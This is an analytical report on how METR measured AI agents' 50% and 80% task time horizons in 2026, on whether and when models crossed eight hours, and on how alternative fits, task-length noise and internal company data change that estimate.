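Cotra, by then at METR, revised her forecast on 5 March. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, given its wide interval and the shortage of long tasks. But METR's suite had 19 tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, four of them reliably. AI agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

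Her new figure does not require progress to accelerate. Going from 12 hours on 5 February to 100 hours on 31 December takes 3.06 doublings in 329 days, or one every 107 days, which is about the rate METR had found on TH1 for the period since 2024. Her forecast rose because she used a higher starting point and stopped giving weight to the slower long-run trend.

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described a similar change of mind. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex had performed well above his expectations. He did not consider that much of an update on its own, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months after including TH1.1 and the new models. In early March, the 63 traders in Manifold's *What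 will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put a 70% chance on less than 4.5 months and 5% on more than seven.

So far, the year-end level seems to lie between Cotra's two medians. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the leading models in METR's November update can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast, well below 100 hours, and above the 32 hours to which METR's staff had given a 29% chance. The comparison is loose because the November tasks differ from those the forecasters had in mind.

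Forecasters remained much more cautious about the 80% horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May, after the 50% horizon had reached eight hours. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

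The experts' forecasts of an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by December and eight hours in 2030 are hard to reconcile. The survey gave the best 80% horizon at its launch as 1.5 hours, so reaching 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The December forecast was also too slow. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

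That figure also met the condition in Manifold's market *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which is based on a Metaculus contest question about reaching three hours at 80% success during 2026. Early in the year, traders had put the probability at 79%.

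## The 2026 measurements and how firmly they date the crossing

METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, but other reasonable analyses of the same model range from just over five hours to more than 17. The evidence that models reached eight hours between November 2025 and April 2026 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did so on 5 February.

### Three months of results

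At the end of January 2026, the longest horizon on TH1.1 was Opus 4.5's five hours and 20 minutes. On 4 February METR added GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December, at about 6.6 hours. On 20 February it added Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex, added the same day, was at 6.5 hours, so the crossing depended on Opus 4.6 alone.

Eleven days later METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. As METR explains in its March note, the procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its 50% horizon, and a curve that falls too slowly from those tasks reaches 50% at too long a task length. For weak models, the error made the horizon too short. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 11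 hours and 59 minutes, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It was the first model whose whole interval lay above eight hours. Anthropic had announced it in early April, so if the lower end of the interval must reach eight hours, the crossing came about two months later than the point estimate implies by announcement dates, or 11 weeks later by publication dates.

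### Too few long tasks

The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test these models. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the times for the others are estimates.

Fixing the position of a fitted curve requires tasks on both sides of the 50% point. Opus 4.6 had plenty of evidence on the short side but little on the long side, so its interval is lopsided. The point estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the point estimate. The long tasks added in TH1.1 had recently reduced the upper end for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its point estimate, but that improvement did not carry over to Opus 4.6. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

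By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least once, which is some evidence for the crossing that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. But solving a task once is much easier than solving it half the time. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six runs.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

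Opus 4.6's improvement seems to be real, rather than the result of having seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on optimisation problems generally, which make up most of RE-Bench. However, a suite with fewer such problems would have put the model below eight hours.

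### Other curves through the same data

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models sometimes fail them. If a model succeeds 90% of the time where the curve predicts 99.9%, flattening the whole curve improves the fit a lot, and a flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

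METR then tried around ten other ways of fitting the data. Of these, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With this curve, METR's figures give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes, which is still 4% above the eight-hour threshold.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's standard method on all but one of 12 measures, and used it as the baseline for two statistical models of their own. Both replace the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. These changes matter mainly for AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the success curves from all three methods nearly coincide,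 so the new methods should also put Opus 4.6 only slightly above eight hours. These results are no reason to move the date, but they suggest that the 12-hour figure is too high.

Random error in METR's estimates of task length would also make the horizons too long. The tasks with the longest estimates would tend to be ones that METR overestimated, so a model that solved them would seem more capable than it is. METR tested this by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to what they would be with no error. This gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of seven hours and 38 minutes.

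That adjustment is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%, and METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. In a simpler test, counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so the Opus 4.6 result does not depend on a few greatly overestimated task lengths.

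| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's first estimate | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | about 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
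| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR's alternatives all lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, three of them to below eight hours, but all stay within the 95% interval. Mythos Preview's estimate of 16 hours is further above the threshold. The noise adjustment cut Opus 4.6's estimate by 36%, and the same cut would leave Mythos Preview at a little over ten hours. If Opus 4.6 was not the first model to reach eight hours, Mythos Preview probably was.

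### Errors in the human times

Counting people's failed attempts raises the estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found an increase of 28–47%, which would put Opus 4.6's time horizon between 15 hours 20 minutes and 17 hours 40 minutes.

It could also bring the crossing forward. The estimate for Opus 4.5 would rise from five hours and 20 minutes to between six hours 50 minutes and seven hours 50 minutes, just short of eight hours. The estimate for GPT-5.2 would rise from its original 6.6 hours to between 8.4 and 9.7, which would date the crossing to December 2025. But if the March correction cut GPT-5.2's estimate by the full 20%, the adjusted figure would be under eight hours.

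The effects of the failed attempts and the random noise may largely cancel out. Applying the 28–47% increase to the noise-adjusted figure of seven hours and 38 minutes gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 9.8 to 11.2 hours, not far from METR's corrected estimate. This calculation is rough because the two adjustments come from separate analyses and may overlap, but it is a reason not to take the table above as proof that the true figure is much lower than 12 hours.

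A systematic error in the human times could affect the crossing date more. ErnestScribbler considers an error of a factor of 2.3. If the true times are longer by that factor, GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon rises from three hours and 34 minutes to about eight hours and 12 minutes, and the crossing moves to August 2025. That calculation uses the estimate from before the March correction, and even a small reduction would leave GPT-5 just short of eight hours. If the true times are shorter by that factor, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to about five hours and 13 minutes and a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview falls to about seven hours, so neither had crossed.

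An error that large in all of METR's times seems unlikely, but part of the problem is that skilled people really do differ a lot in speed. The same task can take one person a day and another a morning. The date on which models could do "eight hours of work" therefore depends on whose speed is used to define the eight hours.

This affects the stricter rule too. ErnestScribbler finds that including uncertainty about the human times widens the intervals by 14%. If that widening applies on a logarithmic scale, the lower end for Mythos Preview drops from 8.5 hours to about 7.8, so the first model whose whole interval was above eight hours no longer meets the rule.

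### The longer tasks of November 2026

With TH2, METR could again test leading models on tasks they often fail. The working-week figure that Faisal cites puts their time horizon well past eight hours.

It also allows a rough check on the crossing date. Suppose a model released in early November 2026 has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. That is 2.3 doublings above eight hours, so at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report, the trend would have passed eight hours in late February 2026. The ends of their interval for the doubling time give late November 2025 and mid-June 2026. The February date is surprisingly close to the release of Opus 4.6, given how imprecise "about a working week" is.

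The two suites may not agree, however. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian pointed out that difficulty might stop rising steadily with human time once tasks became longer than those in TH1.1. It could level off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and models would then pass through a range of horizons with little real improvement. It could also rise unusually steeply. A 40-hour horizon on TH2 therefore may not be usefully described as five times an eight-hour horizon on TH1.1.

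METR also tested models on work that a program cannot easily score, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

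METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on a task of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Success on work inside AI companies

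OpenAI's records of its own research show much lower success rates than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents succeeded on 23% of real tasks that take two to four hours in March, the month after METR's result for Opus 4.6, and on 46% in October. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% success on a three-hour task. The models and tasks are different, but the gap is large, and by OpenAI's measure its agents had not quite reached a 50% horizon of even two to four hours by October.

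The average hides big differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. In an earlier report under the same title, OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be right if a few days' work with clear instructions is easier for a model than three hours of some other kinds of work.

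In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that METR's chart badly misrepresents what models can do. He finds that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

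Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's capabilities index, not measured by METR. METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. In an addendum, Naam answers objections, including that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, may simply be far ahead.

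The two sets of hours may also be based on people with different familiarity with the work. METR's hours are those of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes could take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours, a range that includes the figure for Mythos Preview. This could explain most of the remaining difference, but the ratio comes from too few tasks to be conclusive.

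Critics also told Naam that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would distort an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If a quarter of the tasks people hand to an agent can't be done as described, no model can succeed on 80% of them, however short they are.

Even so, Naam is right that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, and he credits METR with recognising this and trying to fix it. METR found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar test at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

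The models of early 2026 still appear to have been useful. In early 2025, METR had found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. According to METR's report on the winter of 2025–26, newer data suggested that AI now sped developers up materially, and the raw data probably understated the effect. Some developers had refused to take part, or had withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to make that work faster.
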